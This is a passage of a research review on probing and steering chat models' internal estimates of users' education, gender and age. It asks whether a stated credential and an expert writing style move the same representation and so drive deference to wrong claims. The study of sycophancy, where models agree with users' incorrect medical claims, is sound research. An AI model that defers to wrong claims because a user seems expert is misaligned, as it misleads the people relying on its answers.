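The Rolls-Royce comparison by Viégas and Wattenberg is evidence of this kind. A linear classifier on word counts adds a fixed amount for each word or phrase, so replacing "Kia" with "Ferrari" would raise its estimate of wealth by about the same amount in "I have a Ferrari car" as in "George told me his friend has a Ferrari car". Viégas and Wattenberg took their result to show that the probe responds mainly when the user owns the car. If so, it is using information that word counts don't contain. This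 gives some reason to think that the wealth probe detects more than the wording, even though it is no more accurate than the word-count classifier on the role-played chats.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) applies a similar idea on a larger scale, to probes that classify which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for three text-only baselines. A similar test set for education would need professors who type like teenagers and school leavers who have picked up a field's jargon.

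### Does accuracy rise with depth because the model works out who the user is?

Chen and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate in the deeper layers. This might be because the model gradually forms a view of its user, but we'd expect the same result if the probes read only wording. The reading probe always uses the vector of the same word, the final "is" of its added sentence. Before the first layer, that vector is identical in every chat, so no probe could do better than chance. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, layer by layer, and even a rough summary of which words had occurred would raise accuracy.

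Results from a deep layer are better evidence that a probe reads more than the wording when they beat a word-count baseline. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes classify descriptions into ten emotions. A word-count baseline was right 54.6% of the time, and a probe on the initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, was right 54.5% of the time. A probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. The nine extra points suggest that the model's processing had made information available that word counts miss. The education probes only match their word-count baseline.

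Raw accuracy can mislead about which of two layers is more informative. Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But the second-layer probe was much worse at memorising random labels, so its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may have scored better only because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

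### Steering is a better reply

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. A probe's accuracy, even far above the floor, therefore can't show that the model uses what the probe found. Steering can show this, even when the probe's normalised score is low. The control probe was less accurate than the word counts, but steering with its weights succeeded on all 30 education questions.

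So the control probe's weights contain something related to education that the model's output depends on, but this may not be an estimate of the *user's* education. If the probe learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a graduate, adding its weights might just make the model write more like that, and GPT-4 would still match the answer to the graduate. The later comparison with details given in the prompt makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

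A steering direction may also change more than one attribute. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed one user attribute at a time in Llama-3.1-8B through a compressed vector of user information, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user. The answer about the intended attribute flipped in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random vector of the same size, but answers about the other attributes also flipped in 37% of cases on average.

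### Do the probes work on real people?

The TalkTuner estimates carried over partly to real users, averaging 78% accuracy in the user study. Later gender probes matched 89.5% of the Reddit writers. Text written by people is a good test because patterns in GPT-3.5's writing shouldn't help the probes there.

In other areas, activation probes have outperformed classifiers based on wording on this kind of test. In one case that Garg reanalysed, researchers trained probes for truth on statements comparing the size of numbers and tested them on Spanish-English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a classifier trained on word and letter counts from the same statements scored 49%, about chance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic data did significantly worse than an activation probe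 on the paper's evaluation datasets.

Making the same case for user attributes would require the word-count classifier's score on the same Reddit comments. That score might be below 89.5%, since the classifier scored 0.76 for gender on Llama-2-Chat's conversations. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because Reddit writers may reveal their gender more openly than Llama-2-Chat's role-players did.

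For education, the evidence from real people is much weaker because it comes from 19 participants, most of them highly educated. Holmov and colleagues also found reason for caution in three models. Probes trained on explicit cues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on new examples of such cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations labelled with the model's own stated beliefs.

A more direct test would train one classifier on the word counts alone and another on the counts and activations together. Any improvement must come from information that the activations make easier to use. When Garg did this for Othello-GPT, adding the activations did not help with the black and white labels but added 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs". On the role-played education chats, the gain could be three points at most, so the test needs messages from real people whose schooling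 the researchers know.

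## Which features of a message move the education estimate?

Language models can guess people's education from their ordinary writing, without a probe. The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred OKCupid dating profiles written in 2012 and asked for the writer's education. The model was right 79% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a baseline that used only how common each education level was.

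The OKCupid users reported their own education, so these labels are better than the role-played chats' labels. But some users mentioned their education in their essays. The first example profile in the post begins with the writer going to college in the Midwest and driving to California after "undergrad". The researchers tested this problem for gender by dropping profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender, and accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%. They did not repeat this check for education, so the 79% accuracy for education mixes schooling that people stated with schooling that showed in their writing.

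In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar ability with Reddit comments. In one example, GPT-4 infers that a user lives in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time across eight attributes but only 67.8% of the time for education, its second-worst result after income. The researchers produced the reference answers by reading the profiles, so the 67.8% measures agreement with their judgements rather than with the users' actual education.

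Expertise seems hard to guess too. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models a company's Slack messages and compared the models' estimates of 27 people's knowledge with those people's own ratings. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points out of 100 on average, and more messages from a person helped only slightly.

Conversations with chatbots may reveal even less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries who had reported their education. The large open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 33.0 out of 100 at naming the education level. Random guessing would score 33.3, and always naming the most common level would score 59.7. Linear probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, generally beat such baselines in some of the later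 layers, but they scored low on every attribute, reaching at most about 40 with the full set of classes and about 70 with two balanced classes.

This is far from the 96% that the TalkTuner probe reached on role-played chats. People write about themselves in a dating profile but may reveal nothing about themselves when they ask a chatbot about immigration policy. The topic can still be a weak clue. In these conversations, people who had finished only secondary school talked more about pets, and people with more education talked more about travel and relationships.

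### Changing one feature at a time

Two real messages usually differ in topic, vocabulary, grammar and length at once. The 2026 forum post *What gives you away* separated some of these features with minimal pairs, each consisting of two versions of a message that differ in one respect. For example, a pair for grammar might contrast "How do I store fresh basil?" with "How should fresh basil, once one has cut it, be stored?"

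The author started with 48 neutral messages about everyday subjects such as travel, cooking, money and tech support. With help from the chatbot Claude, the author edited them in ten ways, which gave 520 pairs. The author ran both messages in each pair through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured how far the edit moved the outputs of five probes, for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. The method refines that of Chen and colleagues, who deleted single words from messages.

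| Edit | Effect on the education estimate |
| --- | --- |
| More complex grammar | z = 7.2, mostly upwards |
| Explicit self-disclosure | z = 6.8 |
| Typos | changes the predicted class in 8% of cases, downwards with one exception |
| All lowercase, or no punctuation | lowers the predicted class in 7% of cases |
| "I'm" changed to "I am" | almost none |
| American spelling changed to British | almost none |

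Writing "I am" instead of "I'm" makes a message more formal without making its grammar more complex. This edit barely changed the probe's estimate, so complex grammar probably doesn't affect the estimate just by making a message more formal.

The z-score compares an edit's effect with the effect of random edits, because almost any change to a message moves a probe a little. If m is the average movement for one kind of edit, m₀ the average for random edits and s the spread of the random movements, then the usual definition is

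z = (m − m₀) / s.

In the post, an emoji moved the probe's gender estimate by 0.62 logits on average, while random edits moved it by 0.035. A logit is the probe's total before σ turns it into a probability. The emoji's effect has a z-score of 23.4, which implies a spread of (0.62 − 0.035) / 23.4, or 0.025 logits.

If random edits scatter the education probe's output by about the same amount, a z-score of 7.2 means complex grammar moved it by only about 0.2 logits, enough to raise an estimate of 50% to about 55%. An effect can therefore be small even when it stands out clearly from random edits. The post also reports an upward push from complex grammar of around 17% with one edit, which probably means the predicted class rose in 17% of the pairs.

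The figures for typos and punctuation count only cases where the predicted class changed, so they depend on how close each original message was to the border between two classes. They also rest on few messages. If the author added typos to each of the 48 messages once, 8% is four messages.

### Where the signal travels

The author used activation patching to see how information about an edit reaches the end of the message, where the probes read it. For example, two versions of a message might be identical except that one contains an emoji. At each layer in turn, the author copied the activations of the shared tokens from one version into the other and checked how much of the difference between the two probe readings remained.

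In the early layers, most of the information about the emoji is still in the emoji's own vector, so copying the other tokens' vectors changes little. Attention then moves the information to later tokens, including the last one, and from that point on, copying the shared tokens' vectors also copies the emoji's effect. The median layer for this shift was around 16 of the model's 28 for emojis and self-disclosures, and around 6 for contractions and similar changes in formality.

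This could mean that the model detects formality in early layers and makes inferences about the user in later ones. But changing contractions hardly moved any of the probes, so the layer 6 result is based on a very small difference. The author also patched only the ten pairs with the largest movement in each category, and those pairs may not be typical. The post reports no changeover layer for grammar, so we can't tell from the patching whether grammar and self-disclosure reach the education probe at the same depth.

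### Do other models react to the same features?

Retraining the probes on three larger models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and rerunning all 520 pairs produced a similar ranking of effect sizes. The ranking covers 50 combinations of ten kinds of edit and five attributes, and each larger model's ranking correlated with the original at between 0.88 and 0.92. The z-score for grammar's effect on education ranged from 5.8 to 15.0.

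The pattern is therefore not specific to one small model, but it might still come from the probes' training data. The probes copy the TalkTuner design, and the word counts in *How High Is 0.6?* make it plausible that they learned GPT-3.5's portrayal of school leavers. If so, they would react to the same features in any chat model.

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) provides some evidence that doesn't depend on GPT-3.5. Deas and McKeown trained probes to detect how competent a message's writer seems, using messages that each chat model had generated itself. For example, when told to write as a "caring, unintelligent" user, Llama-3.1-8B produced "hey i dont no alot bout computors". Messages meant to sound less competent contained more informal words and internet slang. At most layers, the probes beat classifiers that used word counts, though plain word counts are poor at picking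 up differences in style.

Deas and McKeown then applied the Llama-3.1-8B probe to text by real people. Tweets scored lower on competence the more they resembled African American Language, a variety of English associated with many African Americans. The same gap appeared in paired texts that expressed the same content in African American Language and in the English typical of white Americans. The probe measured competence, not education, but the result suggests a probe that responds to grammar may underestimate people who write in a dialect, however much schooling they have.

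### How much can these readings tell us?

The gender probe in *What gives you away* gives a neutral message a 0.94 chance of coming from a man. "As a dad of three" raises this to 0.996, while "as a mum of three" lowers it only to about 0.5. Both phrases move the probe by 2.75 logits, in opposite directions, but the changes in probability differ because the neutral message already scores far towards "male".

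A commenter suggested that this starting point might come from the probe rather than the model. The author then asked the model directly for the user's gender after one neutral message, and it answered "male" 78% of the time. So the model probably does have such a default, although the probe put it higher, at 85%. Either way, changes in the probe's readings are more trustworthy than the absolute readings.

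A second, more worrying oddity is that the gender probe scores "My husband and I" as slightly more male than "My wife and I". The author found that mentioning a brother, a sister or another person with a clear gender tends to move the estimate towards that person's gender, although "I have a husband" does score as female. The probe therefore partly responds to people other than the user. If the education probe does the same, "my sister is a professor" would raise the estimate of the user's own education.

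The near tie between grammar and self-disclosure is the result closest to our two metoprolol messages, but there are reasons not to read much into it. The author did not match the edits for strength. "I have a PhD" would presumably move the estimate further than "I did an evening class", and a sentence with three subordinate clauses further than a sentence with one. Rewriting a sentence's grammar also changes more words than most other edits do, and that alone may move the probe. The author also tested the same self-disclosures against all five probes, so some of the disclosures may have been unrelated to schooling.

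None of the ten edits added technical vocabulary, so the study doesn't test jargon such as "beta-receptor upregulation". Complex grammar is only one part of an educated style, and it isn't evidence of expertise in cardiology. Even if a credential and jargon changed the probe's estimate equally, they could change the activations in different directions.

The evidence on stated occupations is better. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which users said outright whether they were rich or poor. Each message also described someone else, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to separate the user's wealth from other people's. When users gave only their occupation, the probes' estimate of the user's class tended to be higher for occupations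 with higher median wages, with a rank correlation of 0.70 in GPT-OSS 20B and about 0.4 in two other models. They did not study education, but if the education estimate works the same way, "I am a cardiologist" should raise it without any mention of a degree.

### How the estimate changes during a conversation

The minimal pairs use single messages, while real conversations give a model more evidence. In the TalkTuner user study, the average accuracy of the estimates rose from about 55% at the start, according to *Language Models Model Us*, to 78% after six turns. The model might be combining evidence from the whole conversation, or the probe might mostly reflect the latest message.

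A 2025 blog post tested how quickly Llama-3.2-3B's estimate of a user's age changes when a new user takes over. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In some conversations the users announced the change, as when a child went to bed and his mother took over the computer. In others the change was unannounced, as when a child's questions about a pirate teddy bear were followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines. The age probe switched almost immediately after an announcement. Without one, it took up to two more turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

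The topic changed along with the user, so the apparently quick update to the model's estimate may reflect the new topic rather than the new user. In the same post, nouns associated with an age group, such as "dinosaurs", causally affected the probe's reading. A stricter test would have the new user continue the old topic.

An explicit statement seems to last longer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated users who stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status and then asked for advice over six rounds. When the later messages were neutral, probes on Llama-3.1-8B still identified the stated attribute with more than 90% accuracy at the end. For OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on age fell to 67%. When the later messages mentioned hobbies or foods stereotypically associated with a different group, the estimate sometimes shifted to match that group. For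 Llama, the probe then gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

By analogy, if a user writes "I am a cardiologist" and then types in lowercase with many mistakes, the credential might keep most, but not all, of its effect on the education estimate. None of these studies measured this.

Measuring the education estimate may also require more than one probe. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, that how a model represents the difference between factual and non-factual answers can shift during a conversation. If the representation of education shifts too, a probe trained on the first message could be inaccurate by the tenth, and an apparent change in the estimate might only be a change in how the model encodes education.

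Chatbots that save notes about their users also keep such estimates in writing. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and asked for personal texts such as a dating profile. Between 35% and 49% of what each model wrote about the user was not adequately supported by those facts. In a pilot over eight rounds of conversation, nine of the models added inferred attributes to their notes at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. The pilot used only two invented users and told the models to preserve what they had already noted, so it may underestimate how often models revise their notes. But if a chatbot saves "highly educated" after a user writes a few long sentences, that note can enter the prompt of later conversations, where it might have the same effect as if the user had stated a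 credential.

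## How can one test whether two cues move the same representation?

In *What gives you away*, complex grammar and explicit self-disclosures both shifted the education probe's output. They may still have changed different representations, because a probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, and different changes to those numbers can shift the output in the same way.

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. Adding "I am a cardiologist" to a message changes them by (3, 0), and rewriting the message in an expert style changes them by (0, 3). The output of a probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) rises by 0.71 × 3, or about 2.1, in both cases, even though the two cues change different numbers. Training could easily produce such a probe, because role-played graduates probably mention their degrees and also write like graduates. A classifier that uses both signs will do better than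 one that uses either alone.

If two cues both move the same probe's output, that is weak evidence that they move the same representation. Stronger evidence would be that a probe trained on one cue also works on the other, or that the two cues' contrast vectors point in the same direction. The strongest evidence would be that removing the direction found with one cue cancels the other cue's effect on the model's answers.

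### Training on one cue and testing on the other

In the two-number example, a probe trained only on credentials would have weights (1, 0), so it would not respond to style. Neuroscientists use the same test on brain scans. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015), a review of this work, describes an experiment on the gestures for rock, paper and scissors. In one brain region, one classifier could tell the gestures apart when people made them, and a second classifier could tell them apart when people watched them. But a classifier trained on making the gestures failed on watching them, perhaps because the region contains separate, intermingled groups of neurons for the two.

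Failure to transfer doesn't prove that two cues move different representations. Another group later found transfer between making and watching actions in the same region, after choosing its measurement points differently. Transfer can also work in only one direction, so Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions. In language models, the probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on explicit cues mostly failed on natural conversations, but those conversations differed from the training examples in many ways besides the type of cue.

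How well the probe ranks messages is a better measure than how accurately it labels them. Suppose style changed the activations by (1, 3) instead of (0, 3). The credential probe would put its border at about 1.5, halfway between 0 and 3. Messages in expert style would score 1 and plain ones 0, so the probe would label them all "no credential" and be right half the time, no better than chance. Yet it would rank every expert message above its plain version. Even a perfect ranking, though, only shows that the cues' effects overlap.

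A score well below chance can also show that two representations are related. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, a classifier trained to read a person's own position on a screen scored 0.73 on the position of the prey they had chosen to chase and 0.32 on the position of the prey they had not chosen, where chance was 0.5. The score of 0.32 meant that the brain represented the unchosen prey's position in a related code with left and right reversed.

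Training a credential probe on plain messages and testing it on expert ones can show whether the credential has the same effect in both styles, but not whether the two cues move the same representation. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a similar test in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that had to work out which of two sets of rules applied, then trained classifiers to identify the rules from some types of trial and tested them on types left out of training. The credential probe would succeed in our original example, where the four combinations of cues lie at the corners of a square: (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). The credential has the same effect in either style, even though each cue changes a different coordinate.

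### Comparing the directions

The cosine similarity of two vectors v and w is

cos(v, w) = ⟨v, w⟩ / (|v| |w|),

where |v| is the length of v. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 0) and (0, 3) it is 0. For (3, 0) and (1, 3) it is 0.32.

Real contrast vectors will fall in between, so researchers need to know what counts as a high cosine. Two random vectors of 5,120 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, but two contrast vectors could exceed that even if the cues move different representations, because adding any sentence to a message may shift the activations in some common way. A better baseline is the cosine between the credential vector and the vector for an unrelated statement, such as "I am left-handed".

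Even if two cues move the same representation, the expected cosine between their vectors is also below 1, because researchers estimate each vector from a limited number of noisy examples. To measure the noise, they can split the messages in half and compute each vector separately on each half. If the two credential vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and the two style vectors have a cosine of 0.5, then a credential vector and a style vector, each computed from half the messages, would have a cosine of only about √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63, even if the true directions were identical.

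The answer may also depend on the layer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared a model's direction for agreeing with a user who is right with its direction for agreeing with one who is wrong. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and rose partway back from layer 30. A comparison at a single layer could have suggested either that the two directions were nearly the same or that they were distinct, depending on the layer chosen.

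Vennemeyer and colleagues also point out that two directions can differ without the model using them independently, so they steered the model along each direction. Steering towards agreement with wrong claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other behaviours they measured by about one point at most.

### Removing one cue's direction

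To remove a direction v of length 1 from the activations h, researchers compute

h′ = h − α⟨h, v⟩v.

With α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-number example, removing the style direction (0, 1) does not change the credential's shift of (3, 0). If both cues shifted the activations along (1, 0), removing the style direction would cancel the credential's shift completely.

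Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used this method on cues that hint at a user's race, gender or age. They measured the share of a model's recommended films that were stereotypically associated with each group. In conversations with both race and gender cues, removing Mistral-7B's gender direction cut the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 percentage points and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.4 points. The effects were less separate in Qwen3-8B, where the shares of race-associated and age-associated films fell together in conversations with both cues.

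Yan and colleagues raised α as high as 5. At α = 5, the component along v is reversed and four times its original size, which is closer to steering than to removal. A test of what the model normally uses should stay near α = 1.

Even then, a successful removal can mislead. Suppose that, of the two numbers, only the second affects deference. The credential changes the activations by (3, 0) and raises deference by another route, such as attention to the word "cardiologist". Style changes them by (3, 3), so its direction is (0.71, 0.71). Deleting that direction from the credential's shift turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5). The second number falls and deference falls with it, so the credential appears to have worked through the style direction, even though it never changed the second number.

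Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and show that it occurs in real models. The misleading direction combines a part that responds to the cue but doesn't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but doesn't normally respond to the cue. They found the illusion inside feed-forward blocks and argue that the residual stream is less prone to it.

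Researchers can check for this error by splitting the style vector into a part that lies along the credential vector, here (3, 0), and a part perpendicular to it, (0, 3). Deleting either part alone leaves the second number at 0, so deference doesn't fall and the apparent effect disappears. The opposite error, a false negative, is harder to catch. Makelov and colleagues note that when researchers disable one component, normally inactive ones can take over, which can hide the importance of a direction the model uses.

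### A full experiment

An experiment on the metoprolol question could cross the two cues:

| | No credential | Stated credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain style | "People who take metoprolol for angina can stop it overnight without any risk, right?" | The same message after "I am a cardiologist." |
| Expert style | "In chronic stable angina, abrupt discontinuation of metoprolol carries no risk, right?" | The same message after "I am a cardiologist." |

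The expert version leaves out the remark about beta-receptors from the earlier example because that remark gives a reason for the claim, and a model might reasonably respond to a reason regardless of who offers it. A test of technical arguments would need a plain version that makes the same argument in everyday words.

The user's claim is wrong in half the trials, as in this example, and right in the other half. A cue that makes the model trust the user should increase agreement with both right and wrong claims. These trials need to include some questions the model is unsure about. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that their models could answer unaided, so the models already agreed with nearly every correct claim and had little room to agree more.

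Because every question appears in all versions, researchers can compare answers question by question. Jin and colleagues describe a suitable test, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. When making several comparisons, they divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

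The two cues may also interact. If D is the rate of deference, the interaction is

ψ = (D with both − D with style only) − (D with credential only − D with neither).

If the credential adds 12 points to a plain message but 8 to an expert one, ψ is −4. A negative ψ is weak evidence that the cues share a representation, because their combined effect on the output can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects even when the activations reflect both cues. When Yan and colleagues combined two demographic cues, the activations contained a mixture of both cues' separate shifts, but the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes.

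Next, the researchers compute a contrast vector for each cue from half the questions, then add or remove it on the other half. Several controls are necessary:

- Random vectors of equal size show how much any disturbance of that strength changes deference.
- A vector for an unrelated attribute, such as being left-handed, shows whether any personal detail would have the same effect.
- Messages without a credential need a neutral sentence of the same length, so that the credential vector doesn't just record an extra sentence.
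- Accuracy when the user makes no claim shows whether the intervention has made the model worse at medicine rather than more deferential.

If experimenters add both vectors at once, they also need to check whether any larger effect comes from the added strength alone. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models the same task, such as naming a country's capital, through either examples or instructions, and extracted a vector for each. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they contain different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

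Steering can also work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets and found that for several, it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Models were also often easier to steer towards one answer letter than the other, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when computing the vectors. An experiment on deference should therefore report how much the effect varies across questions and vary which letter marks the user's answer.

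### How much of the effect runs through each direction?

Causal mediation analysis can also measure how much of a cue's effect passes through a chosen component (the indirect effect) and how much bypasses it (the direct effect). In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. The model rated "he" 0.14 times as likely as "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times as likely after "The man said that". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held a component at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but gave the component its value for "man".

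The following numbers are invented. They show deference to wrong claims on questions that the model answers correctly when nobody pushes it.

| Intervention | No credential | Credential | Effect of the credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Style-derived direction removed | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Credential-derived direction removed | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

Removing the style-derived direction eliminates 2 of the 12 points, so 17% of the credential's effect depends on that direction. Removing the credential-derived direction eliminates 10 points, or 83%.

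The "no credential" column is needed to tell how much of the credential's effect depends on the style-derived direction. If removing that direction also lowered deference without the credential from 40% to 38%, the credential's effect would still be 12 points, and none of it would depend on that direction. A more careful test would set the component along the direction to its value without the credential instead of deleting it, since deletion may produce activations that no real message would.

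The two shares add up to 100% only because of the numbers chosen here. If the directions overlapped, both removals would delete the common part, and the shares could add up to more than 100%. A high share is expected for the credential vector, since it is by definition what the credential changes. The 83% is therefore most useful as a benchmark for the style-derived direction, which carries a fifth as much of the effect.

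Detecting an effect this small takes a lot of data. If each condition used different questions, a drop from 52% to 50% would be twice its standard error only with about 5,000 questions per condition. Using the same questions in every condition would reduce that number.

### What would each hypothesis predict?

Both cues might change a single estimate of the user's education or expertise, which then affects how readily the model defers. The cues might instead affect deference separately, without a shared estimate. Or the model might form an estimate from both cues but not use it when deciding whether to agree.

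| Test | One shared estimate | Separate channels | Estimate not used when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues move one probe | yes | possibly | yes |
| A probe trained on one cue works on the other | yes | little better than for an unrelated attribute | yes |
| Cosine of the contrast vectors | high | near that for an unrelated attribute | clearly above that for an unrelated attribute |
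| Removing the direction both cues share | cancels much of both cues' effect on deference | no such direction to remove | leaves deference almost unchanged |

A chat model could plausibly estimate its user's education without that estimate affecting how readily it defers. *Represented but misread* divides a model's judgement into two steps, one that encodes the text's cues in an internal representation and one that turns the representation into an answer. It cites evidence of a similar gap, in which models encode whether they wrote a text themselves but fail to report it.

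To test whether a model represents a user's expertise without that estimate affecting how readily it defers, researchers have to remove only the part that the two contrast vectors share, because the full credential vector may include other changes that do affect deference. Steering alone can't rule out an unused estimate, because a large enough intervention may change the answer even if ordinary variation between users never does.

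Separate channels are the hardest to establish, because that requires showing that a shared representation is absent. Davidson and colleagues found no common task representation with their methods, but acknowledge that this does not prove their models lacked one. The mediation experiment can at least limit how much of the credential's effect could run through the style-derived direction. If the estimate were 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5, the data would be hard to reconcile with a share above about 40%.

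## Do a stated credential and an educated writing style move the same representation?

No published study seems to have crossed a credential with a writing style, as the four metoprolol messages do, and compared how a model represents the two. The nearest studies compare what users say about themselves with what their conversations suggest, mostly for gender, race and age. Their results suggest that a statement and an indirect cue often change some of the same activations, but each also changes others, and the two can affect a model's answers quite differently.

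### Training on the model's own guesses

The closest comparison comes from Holmov and colleagues, who studied 13 user attributes, including education, gender, income, trust in AI, and how sophisticated the user's reasoning seems. Their method, *belief self-distillation*, treats a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about its user as its "beliefs", whether or not the answers are correct.

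The researchers first show the model a conversation and ask it about each attribute. For education, the options are "school" and "university". They ask at least four times, varying the wording and the order of the options, since the order can influence the answer. If the model gives "university" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the conversation's label is the average, 0.8, so the researchers don't need to know the user's real education.

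They then take the activation vector h at the conversation's last token, which has 4,096 numbers in these models, and reduce it to 128 numbers with a learned matrix A:

v = A h.

A second copy of the model receives the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Another learned matrix, B, turns v back into a full-length vector, and the researchers add it to the second copy's activations:

h′ = h + B v,

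where h now stands for the second copy's own activations. Training changes only A and B, and it continues until the second copy's answers match the first copy's as closely as possible. The second copy has no other source of information about this user, so anything it needs in order to answer "university" with a probability of 0.8 must pass through the 128 numbers. An ordinary probe only has to predict the model's guess, whereas these directions also have to be able to produce it.

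Holmov and colleagues trained the two matrices for three models on about 50,000 conversations and kept most of the remaining 8,000 for testing. Just under half of the conversations were ordinary chats, and the rest were adversarial prompts of the kind people use to get around a model's safety training.

The researchers trained linear probes on the 128 numbers to check that these still contain the model's guesses. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's picks for that class that are right. To check that the numbers can change the guesses, they took the average v for one class, such as "university", subtracted the average for another, and added the difference through B.

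| Model | Reading: full activations | Reading: 128 numbers | Reading: random vectors | Answers changed: 128 numbers | Answers changed: full activations | Answers changed: random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compression loses little of the information a probe can decode, and it makes steering work much better, especially in Llama. Part of this improvement comes from the learned matrix B. Replacing B with a random matrix of the same shape made steering worse for 85 of the 86 pairs of classes in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

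These figures are averages over all 13 attributes. Reasoning complexity, classed as "simple", "moderate" or "sophisticated", is probably the attribute closest to implied expertise. Steering changed the model's answer about it in 100% of cases in Llama, 55% in Qwen and 60% in OLMo. For the five social and demographic attributes, which include education, the averages were 79% in Llama, 59% in Qwen and 50% in OLMo. So researchers can change a model's guess about how sophisticated its user is, but these results don't show whether a stated credential changes it too.

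### From statements to conversations and back

To compare explicit cues, Holmov and colleagues wrote four sentences for each class of each attribute, such as "I don't have much money" for low income. They put these sentences in front of 100 everyday tasks, which gave about 15,000 short messages. They trained one set of probes on these messages to predict what the user had said, and another on the natural conversations to predict the model's own guesses. They then tested both sets on both kinds of text.

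| Model | Probes trained on | Macro-F1 on statements | Macro-F1 on conversations | AUC on statements | AUC on conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | statements | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | statements | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | conversations | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-3-7B | statements | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
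| OLMo-3-7B | conversations | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

All of these probes read the full activations. Probes on the 128 numbers did slightly worse, with macro-F1 between 0.52 and 0.70. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random member of a class higher than a random non-member. Chance is about 0.34 for macro-F1 and 0.5 for AUC.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that explicit cues can produce representations quite different from those that arise in natural conversation. In support of this, probes trained on statements did barely better than chance on conversations. But probes trained only on conversations ranked the statements correctly 86% to 92% of the time, so statements and conversations probably change related parts of the activations.

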